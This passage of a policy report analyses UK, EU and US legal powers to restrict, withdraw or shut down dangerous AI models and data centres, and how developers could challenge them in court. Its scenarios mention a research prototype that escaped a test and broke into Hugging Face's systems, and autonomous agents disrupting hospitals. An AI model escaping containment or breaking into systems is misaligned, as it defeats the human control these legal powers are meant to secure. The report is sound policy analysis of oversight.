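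An older power, section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, might help with the networks. To protect public safety, public health or national security, the secretary of state can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a communications network or service. This power suits internet providers much better than AI model developers.

A developer with staff and computers in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is more exposed. In case B, if the damage were bad enough to be an emergency, regulations could require the London staff of such a company to hand over logs and explain them that day. No US official has a comparable power over engineers. The Convention bans forced labour but exempts service in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community.

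### Why no government has used Part 2

The CCA replaced the Emergency Powers Act 1920, under which governments proclaimed twelve emergencies, all during strikes and other industrial disputes. Ministers have never made regulations under Part 2, although Britain has had floods, terrorist attacks, fuel shortages and a pandemic since 2004. In most of these crises ministers did not need new law, because the police, councils and health services already had the powers to respond.

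COVID-19 was killing people across the country and plainly met the definition of an emergency, but the government did not use the Civil Contingencies Act (CCA). Instead, in March 2020, it took the Coronavirus Act through Parliament in six days and imposed the first lockdown through regulations under a 1984 public health law. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the Commons, told MPs that the government had known about the problem early enough for any use of the CCA to be open to legal challenge. He argued that if there was time to pass a bill, ministers should pass one.

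Critics suspected that the government had chosen the 1984 law for its weaker scrutiny, an argument made by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge. Part 2 of the CCA would have required ministers to get Parliament's approval within a week and to remake the regulations every 30 days. Both explanations may be right, and neither depends on the facts of a pandemic, so either could also keep the CCA from being used in an AI crisis.

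The legal argument for using it would be stronger this time, though. In 2020 ministers had a public health law written for infectious diseases, but Britain has no comparable law for a dangerous AI model. The strength of the argument would also depend on how much time ministers had. In case C, with hospitals already failing, six days would be too long to wait for a bill. In case A, ministers might well have time to pass a short Act against one model, and a judge could ask why they had not done so.

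### Part 1 and the list of responders

Part 1 of the CCA covers planning, and organisations use it all the time. Its definition of an emergency is almost the same as Part 2's, except that the threat need only be to "a place" in the UK, rather than to the whole country, one of its four nations or an English region.

The duties depend on which list an organisation is on.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
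|---|---|---|
| Who is on the list | Councils, police, fire and ambulance services, major hospitals, NHS England, the Environment Agency and others | Electricity and gas networks, water companies, telephone networks, railways, airports, ports, the Health and Safety Executive, the Met Office and others |
| Main duties | Assess the risk of emergencies, keep plans, warn and inform the public | Cooperate with Category 1 responders and share information with them |

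Neither list includes AI developers, cloud companies, data centre operators or banks. The lists also omit the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which leads the technical response to cyberattacks, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Both bodies can still help in a crisis, but the CCA gives them no planning duties and no right to information.

This leaves a gap in case C. A hospital planning for a power cut can expect the electricity network to cooperate, but if it wants to plan for the failure of an AI system it uses every day, the developer has no duty under the CCA to answer its questions. Similarly, a council can't require a cloud company to join an emergency exercise.

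Ministers could close much of this gap without a new Act. They can add organisations to the lists by order if both Houses approve, and the CCA does not limit the additions to public bodies or utilities. If they added frontier AI developers to Category 2, a minister could direct a developer in writing to give information about an emergency to a listed responder that asked for it. This power would apply when there was no time to make regulations, and a direction could last up to 21 days. The High Court could enforce the direction.

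That would make it easier to get the logs in case B, at least where the developer had a presence in Britain. Ministers would also have to list the AI Security Institute, because only listed bodies can receive information in this way. A police force could receive the logs today, but it might not know how to use them. Even for a listed developer, Part 1 would support only planning, cooperation and information sharing, so an order to stop a model would still need Part 2 or another law.

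### The proposed power to shut down data centres

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025. It updates Britain's main cybersecurity regulations, which date from 2018, and extends them to more kinds of company, including data centre operators. MPs and peers used the bill to argue about emergency powers over AI, although it was not meant as an AI law.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause headed *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. By early June 2026 it had eleven other supporters: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. Computer Weekly described it as a kill switch in *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The clause would make data centre operators responsible for preparing for a shutdown, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress would give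 that job to developers.

The secretary of state could act if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. Such a risk includes large-scale disruption to essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The AI could have acted on its own or on a person's instructions.

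| | Part 2 of the CCA | Sobel's clause |
|---|---|---|
| What ministers can order | Nearly anything an Act of Parliament could | The shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that it uses or deploys |
| Parliament's role | Must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them | Receives a report within seven days and should get a debate |
| When it ends | After 30 days at most, unless ministers make new regulations | No fixed date, but an operator must complete a review before reopening |
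| Preparation | No duties for AI companies or data centres | Shutdown equipment, secure communications and regular exercises |

The clause covers only AI that a data centre makes available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. It probably would not have covered case B, because the research prototype that escaped in July was available to neither. It would have covered case C if the model met that condition and the agents were running in Britain. In case A, a jailbreak alone would not have been enough, and officials would have had to wait until attackers had used the model to compromise an important system. The clause would not have covered case E, which involves no compromised system.

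Where the clause did apply to a British site, ministers could in principle have ordered the same shutdown under the CCA. The main benefit of Sobel's clause would have been to make operators plan and practise for a shutdown. Under the CCA, a minister might sign an order and then discover that nobody knew whom to call, how to prove that the call was genuine, or which machines to turn off. The clause would also have let operators ask the High Court to cancel some emergency measures or order compensation.

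The clause allowed, but did not require, the secretary of state to create the power through later regulations, so the power would not have been available as soon as the Bill passed.

MPs debated the clause alongside many other amendments on 16 June 2026 and passed the Bill that day without it. They also voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have required a government strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. On 12 June, the US order to Anthropic had cut off all users of Fable 5, including those in Britain. Onwurah cited that order in the debate as a reason to worry about decisions made abroad.

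### The peers' amendment and the government's refusal

The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea in the House of Lords with an amendment for emergency powers over AI systems and data centres. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reported the objection that British firms would also need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology. That is a fair point, because turning off a model does not help a hospital that cannot work without it.

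The government refused the new power in September. There is a reasonable case for refusing, because ministers already have the CCA for the worst emergencies, and Part 4 of the Bill would let the secretary of state direct regulated companies in the interests of national security. These companies would include data centre operators, so a minister might be able to direct one to disconnect a dangerous AI system without closing the site or making emergency regulations.

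But Part 4 also has gaps. Its powers depend on a risk to national security, which officials could easily show if a foreign state were attacking hospitals, but less easily if a commercial model were malfunctioning. Which AI companies the Bill regulates is also uncertain. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service to find out whether the definition already included chatbots, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). If it does not, a minister could direct the company that owns the data centre but perhaps not the company that runs the model. The power to give directions also does not ensure that anyone has rehearsed a shutdown.

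Supporters still want a new power. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has also proposed emergency powers for AI. On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, which has a section on the power to stop. The same month, the Lords National Resilience Committee warned that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including foreign cyberattacks. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Lords committee found Britain dangerously underprepared for crises that spread from one sector to another. Case C is a crisis of that kind.

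### What ministers added instead

In August the government proposed adding other powers to the Bill. These covered essential services and included a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). In case D, such a ban could keep a dangerous foreign model out of hospitals and power companies. The public could still use the model, as with the US order that removed DeepSeek from federal agencies. The ban would work best before a crisis, because it would not remove what an organisation already has.

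On 19 October the government proposed an amendment about AI itself. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to find out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Elle Smith's critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

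These are mainly powers to obtain information. They would be most useful after an incident like case B, when investigators want to examine the model and learn why it broke in. If the developer in case A refused to withdraw its model, the government might prove by testing it that the model was dangerous, but these powers would not let the government stop it. The powers would also be hard to enforce abroad. Parliament can make a law that applies to a company in San Francisco, but British officials cannot enter its offices. They would depend on the company's wish to keep doing business in Britain, which is a strong incentive for a large developer but no incentive for an anonymous group that publishes model weights.

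The Bill would also speed up reporting. Regulated companies would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The notices would go to both the regulators and the NCSC. The duty would cover some incidents that had not yet disrupted any service, so a company might have to report AI agents that had got into its network but done no damage. A proposed Commons amendment would have required the authorities to pass technical details of incidents involving AI to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. Without such a rule, the people best able to recognise a frontier model's behaviour might hear about these incidents late.

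As of early December 2026, the Bill is not law. It reached the Lords on 17 June, and peers began examining it in detail on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's page on the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. The two Houses must agree on the final text before the Bill can receive royal assent. After that, the government plans to consult the industry and make further regulations before the October measures on AI take full effect.

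## The EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act expressly lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks). The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. US law has no such express power. The EU's power suits case A, where the developer has turned down an informal request, but it covers only the EU market. It probably does not cover an unreleased prototype, and it can do little about the downloaded copies in case D.

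### The steps against a model

The Act (Regulation 2024/1689) calls a model's developer its "provider" and makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of the enforcement. It consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can receive warnings from a scientific panel of independent experts.

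| Step | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or is capable enough for the Act's strictest rules | The scientific panel |
| Request for documents and information (Article 91) | The Commission needs them to check compliance, or the panel needs them for its work | The Commission |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | The AI Office, after consulting the Board |
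| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | The Commission |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or negligently | The Commission, after hearing the provider |

The Commission can start an evaluation without an alert, and Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission requests withdrawal. It does require one before the Commission requests mitigation of a systemic risk, even though mitigation is the milder measure. A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely, for example by threatening public health or security. A developer would argue that withdrawal must need at least as much evidence as mitigation. The wording supports the Commission's position, but EU law also requires its measures to be proportionate, so it would have to explain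 why mitigation would not be enough.

The Commission should also identify a breach, because a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* presents withdrawal as a way to enforce providers' obligations. In case A, the obvious obligation to cite is Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A developer that knows of a serious jailbreak and does nothing about it has probably breached that article.

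To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand much more access than a customer has. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets out the procedure, lists the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, objected to this power in the draft because providers need logs to detect intruders. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, supported it because a provider that could watch the tests might adjust the model's behaviour. Both concerns are reasonable. The final text allows the Commission to have logging turned off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality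 of the evaluation require.

### What "request" means

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission's first letters under the Act added to the confusion because they were titled "Simple request for information", as Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but must not give a misleading reply. Article 91 of the Act does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones. A provider "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine it for not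 replying.

A request for withdrawal is still weaker than an order officials can carry out themselves. The Act gives the Commission no power to switch off a provider's servers. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. A rich developer could keep selling the model in the meantime and treat the fine as a cost. Daily penalties would make that harder, but Uuk noted that neither Article 101 nor the draft procedure set out when or how the Commission could impose them on model providers. The final procedure does not fill this gap, since it mentions such penalties only in its rules on time limits.

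### Interim measures before an evaluation ends

The Act does not mention interim measures against general-purpose models, but the Commission added them in Article 5(3) of the July 2026 implementing regulation. It can now order them by decision when a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects makes the matter urgent. It also needs a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence so far points to a breach. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the Commission does not have to finish an evaluation before ordering them.

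CCIA Europe argued that this goes beyond the Act, because an implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the law it rests on. That would be a developer's best legal argument, but the Commission has a good precedent. In *Camera Care* (1980), the EU's top court held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation it was enforcing did not mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to matter. A court might find that this precedent does not apply, since competition law let the Commission order companies to end an infringement, while Article 93 only lets it "request" measures.

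CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. This objection is weaker, because Article 94 of the Act gives them the procedural rights in EU product law. They normally have at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but in an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear them afterwards.

Uuk wanted the regulation to state that interim measures can apply to models already in use, and to allow them after formal proceedings towards a fine have begun. The final text does neither. Not mentioning models already in use probably matters little for a hosted model, because the Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use, which a developer does every time it serves a customer. Not allowing interim measures after proceedings begin could force the Commission to delay opening proceedings so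 that it can still order them.

Article 101 does not let the Commission fine a provider for disobeying an interim decision. The Commission would be wise to send a request under Article 93 at the same time as the decision, because it can fine a provider for refusing that request.

### When the powers began, and their use so far

The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the implementing regulation followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide by the consultancy Advisori, explains that providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 do not face full enforcement until 2 August 2027.

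The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, amended the Act but did not change these powers, leaving Articles 88 to 94 and 101 as they were. It made larger changes to the rules on AI systems.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), more than thirty providers received them, and some requests were about safety and others about copyright. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By early December the Commission had not announced any fines or any request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

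### Models and AI systems

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product that people can use, such as a chatbot or a hospital's triage tool built on a frontier model. Withdrawing one dangerous product leaves the others built on the same model available, so it is often more proportionate than withdrawing the model itself.

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, national authorities can have an AI system withdrawn or recalled. If an authority has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can take the system off its national market itself.

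The Digital Omnibus gave some of this work to the AI Office. The Office now supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems that form part of very large online platforms. The German authority would still supervise a German company selling hospital software built on an OpenAI model. For the systems it supervises, the Office can inspect premises in the EU, order a withdrawal or recall, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

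In case A, officials might therefore prefer to act against the developer's chatbot, because they could threaten the developer with daily penalties. But they would need to show that the chatbot broke a rule for AI systems, and most of the demanding rules cover only "high-risk" uses such as hiring or critical infrastructure. The Omnibus postponed those rules until December 2027 or August 2028. For now, the Commission has a better case against the model under Article 55.

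### Case B and unreleased models

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release, according to Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face in July was never meant for release, so the Commission probably could not have evaluated or withdrawn it.

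The research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. An accidental escape into Hugging Face's real systems fits that definition badly, because OpenAI did not mean to test anything on them.

The Commission has a better argument about the models that OpenAI does sell in Europe. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate risks from developing and using its most capable models, and to protect them and their infrastructure against cyberattack. Officials can therefore ask how the company contains its tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office has sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin's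 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. If it does, the likely result is a fine or a binding promise to contain tests better, since OpenAI has already deactivated the prototype.

A separate exclusion covers AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a developer sells the same model to an army and to the public, the exclusion does not cover the public version. But the Commission would have even less authority in case B if the model had escaped from a test of a system built solely for an intelligence agency.

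### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
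- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Critics object that this definition suits systems, not models. It was written for products such as a medical device that gives a wrong diagnosis, where someone is harmed and the manufacturer can trace the fault. A model can become dangerous before anyone is hurt, for example when thieves steal its weights or it escapes from a test. A jailbroken model that helps an attacker is also not malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. And if the harm occurs in another company's product, the model's developer may never hear of it.

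Even in case C, if water companies restored supplies after four days, a developer could argue that the disruption was serious but not "irreversible". Harm to patients would be a safer basis for requiring a report.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fills part of the gap. Signatories agree to send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach that involves the model, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights, and within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. No one has reported that the July break-in caused any of the four harms in the Act's definition. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI nevertheless notified the EU about it under the Act. OpenAI may have done so because of the code.

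### Case A, day by day

Suppose the developer in case A sells its model in Europe. The Act sets few deadlines, so the timings below are estimates for an urgent case.

| Time | What the Commission could do | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Try the jailbreak on the public version of the model, as any customer could | Decline to withdraw it |
| Days 1 to 3 | Request the developer's own test results, with a short deadline | Answer, or ask for more time |
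| Days 4 to 10 | Order interim measures and request withdrawal | Block European users, or refuse |
| Weeks 2 to 6 | Evaluate the model and discuss a fix | Offer commitments, or ask a court to suspend the measures |
| Months 2 to 4 | Make the commitments binding, or keep the restriction in place | Return to the market with stronger safeguards |
| Several months or more | Fine the developer if it refused | Challenge the fine |

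The early dates are optimistic. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began, though there was no emergency. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office could move faster if it prepared the legal documents in advance and had outside experts ready. The implementing regulation lets it keep a standing list of these experts.

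The commitments would resemble the undertakings that Anthropic gave the US government in June, but would have a clearer legal basis. Article 93 lets the Commission make a provider's commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

A withdrawal would not necessarily protect Europe from the attackers. The developer could comply by blocking customers in the EU, and someone outside the EU could still use the jailbroken model against a hospital in Madrid. The hospital's security staff, however, might lose access to the model. A withdrawal would help more if the developer chose to fix the model everywhere rather than lose the European market.

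### Recalling the copies in case D

The Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, while a recall aims to get a product back from users, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions refer to AI systems, but Article 93 also applies them to models. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because users have nothing to return.

In case D, the Commission could request that the foreign company take down its download page, close its hosted service in Europe and tell users to delete their copies. It might also ask the company to press other websites to remove copies they host. If the company cooperated, all of this could happen within days. But a request under Article 93 binds only the provider, not the people who hold copies. CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be "technically unworkable, especially for open-source models", and this is true for copies that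 people have already downloaded.

The Commission would not gain much by pursuing the people who alter the model. Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version, but the Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens only if the change used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

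A European business that keeps running an old copy does not break the Act just by ignoring the recall. An order under IEEPA could go further and forbid that use. National authorities could use Article 79 to withdraw products built on the model, but only one at a time and only if those products broke the rules for AI systems. The Commission would also struggle to collect a fine if the company had no staff, money or customers in Europe.

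### The crisis mechanism for very large platforms

The EU has another emergency power in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms. Article 36 applies in a crisis, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission can then require very large platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and, if so, to take proportionate steps to stop contributing. It can act only on a recommendation from a board of national regulators. The measures last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by three more.

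Case C would meet this trigger if hospitals failed across several countries, even if nobody knew who was running the agents. But the mechanism covers only services the Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A designated social network might have to limit accounts run by the agents or display official health advice prominently. A designated search engine might have to stop showing links to the weights in case D. The power could also reach an AI assistant built into a designated platform. It would not cover a cloud company's data centre, or a model that developers use through their own software.

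The platform also chooses the measures. The Commission can tell it to deal with the threat and can question whether its response is adequate, but cannot use Article 36 to order it to remove a particular model.

### Asking the EU courts to suspend a measure

A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a withdrawal request, normally within two months. The Commission might argue that a "request" is not a binding act, so the developer cannot sue until it is fined. That argument would probably fail, because EU courts look at a measure's legal effects rather than its name, and refusing the request exposes the developer to a large fine.

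The measure stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court's president grants interim relief, which the developer must apply for separately. The developer has to show that its case has some merit, that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. In a very urgent case, the president can suspend the measure provisionally within days, before the Commission has replied.

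Amazon's experience under the Digital Services Act suggests how the EU courts might handle a provider's request to suspend such a measure. In July 2023 Amazon asked the General Court to suspend several of its duties as a very large platform, including a duty to publish details of the advertisements it carried. The court's president suspended that duty in September, because publication would have revealed confidential information that Amazon could never take back. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the higher court, reversed the decision, finding that Amazon's case had some merit and the harm was real, but that the public interest in the law outweighed that harm.

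The developer in case A could easily satisfy the first condition by arguing that the implementing regulation exceeds the Act. Irreparable harm would be harder to prove, because the courts usually hold that money can compensate for lost sales, unless the company might not survive. A large developer would therefore probably fail, while a start-up with nearly all its income from one model in Europe would have a better chance. Either might do better challenging a demand for the model's weights, since no court could undo a leak.

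## Challenging emergency measures in US courts

A US company that receives an emergency order can go to court the next day and ask a judge to block it, and judges have blocked some orders within about three weeks. The best arguments are usually that no statute allows the order or that officials gave the company no fair chance to respond. An order against an AI model would be harder to fight if it were based on export law, because Congress has exempted that law from most ordinary court review. An order that lasts only a short time may also end before any judge rules on it.

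### Orders that no statute allows

The leading case on a president acting without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two statutes, one of them the DPA, allowed some seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions and relied instead on the president's constitutional powers. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman.

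Judges now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in that case, which made the president's power depend on what Congress had done:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the answer is uncertain.
- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president wins only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot limit.

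Suppose that in case A the president orders the developer to switch off its model and cites no statute. The government would say that Congress has been silent. The developer would reply that the DPA, IEEPA and export law already set conditions for directing companies, and that the president is trying to avoid them. It could add that Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act, but a pending bill is weak evidence of what Congress wants. By contrast, Congress had rejected a power to seize plants during strikes in 1947, which counted against Truman. The developer would probably win, because congressional silence gives a president little support for taking control of a private business at home.

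More often, the president cites a statute and the company argues that it does not authorise the measure. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this power did not include taxing them, and no earlier president had used IEEPA that way. Three of the justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The dissenters argued that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports.

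The ruling does little to protect the foreign company in case D, because IEEPA expressly lets the president prohibit transactions. It helps the American developer in case A more, because to order a withdrawal, officials would have to give an old phrase a new meaning, such as treating a chatbot's answer as an export or a ban on sales as an "allocation". The government could reply that switching off one model is a much smaller step than taxing most of the country's imports, so judges need not demand such clear authority.

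### Free speech

In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. Because the law targeted foreign control rather than any message, they asked only whether it served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. They found that stopping China from collecting data on 170 million American users was a sufficient reason for the law.

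The government could make the same argument about a Chinese company's hosted chatbot, which also collects what its users type. It could not make that argument about the downloaded copies in case D, because a model running on a user's own computer does not have to send anything to its maker. The justices were also reviewing a law that Congress had debated and passed, while a president acting in a crisis might have only a short memo to show a judge.

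An American developer would argue that its model's answers are protected speech, either because the developer shapes them through training or because users have a right to receive them. Courts have not settled this. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Developers can point to a 1999 appeals ruling that encryption source code was speech and that requiring a license to export it was unconstitutional. But the court withdrew that opinion so more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules.

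Even if a model's answers are speech, courts would uphold some restrictions. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. (The government dropped the case after about six months, when similar information appeared elsewhere.) An order to block working code for cyberattacks would therefore be fairly easy to defend. An order to switch off a model that also writes school essays and legal briefs would restrict far more speech, so officials would need to show that no narrower order would work.

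### Notice and a chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a company's property or legal rights. The main precedent on national security orders is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training area. In September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects, and the company never saw the evidence against it.

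The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review the procedure. Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence, but not to classified evidence.

In August 2026 the same court applied similar reasoning to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the government must normally give notice and unclassified evidence before it labels an organisation a security risk, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. Freezing a suspected terrorist group's money can be urgent because a warning would let the group move it.

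The June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 looks weak by this standard, since the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply and the letter it received did not explain the danger. The government would say that a jailbreak spreads quickly once people know about it, which is a good reason to act before holding a hearing, but not to withhold unclassified evidence for weeks. In case A, officials could have given the developer their evidence when they asked it to withdraw the model.

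Winning on this ground may not end the order. Ralls won access to evidence and a chance to respond to it, but the ruling did not give back its wind farms. In Hesai's case, the court sent the listing back to the Pentagon without cancelling it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The most important recent litigation arose from a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, during which the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. On 27 February 2026, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal decisions, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes.

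| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Much the same, plus extracting data or otherwise "manipulating" an information technology product |
| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
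| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost 2-1 on 25 September |

Both statutes concern what the government and its contractors buy. Officials in case A could use them to remove the model from military networks, but not to stop the public from using it.

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March. The government had by then retreated from Hegseth's post. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the government said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The government later conceded that no statute supported the wider boycott.

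In the California case, Lin held in her final decision in August that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a company which openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found procedural errors. The statute requires the Pentagon to discuss less intrusive measures, and it had not discussed any. Its risk assessment came from Emil Michael, an under secretary who was negotiating the contract at the time.

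Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it.

Lin applied the usual test for retaliation to the free speech claim. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Michael had made this difficult by writing in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".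 The contract limits had also been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic lost its *Youngstown* claim. Lin held that exceeding a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation, and that Anthropic had not shown Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. A president seems to have more freedom to direct the government's own purchasing than to take over a steel mill. The agencies' orders were still unlawful because they carried out a retaliatory punishment.

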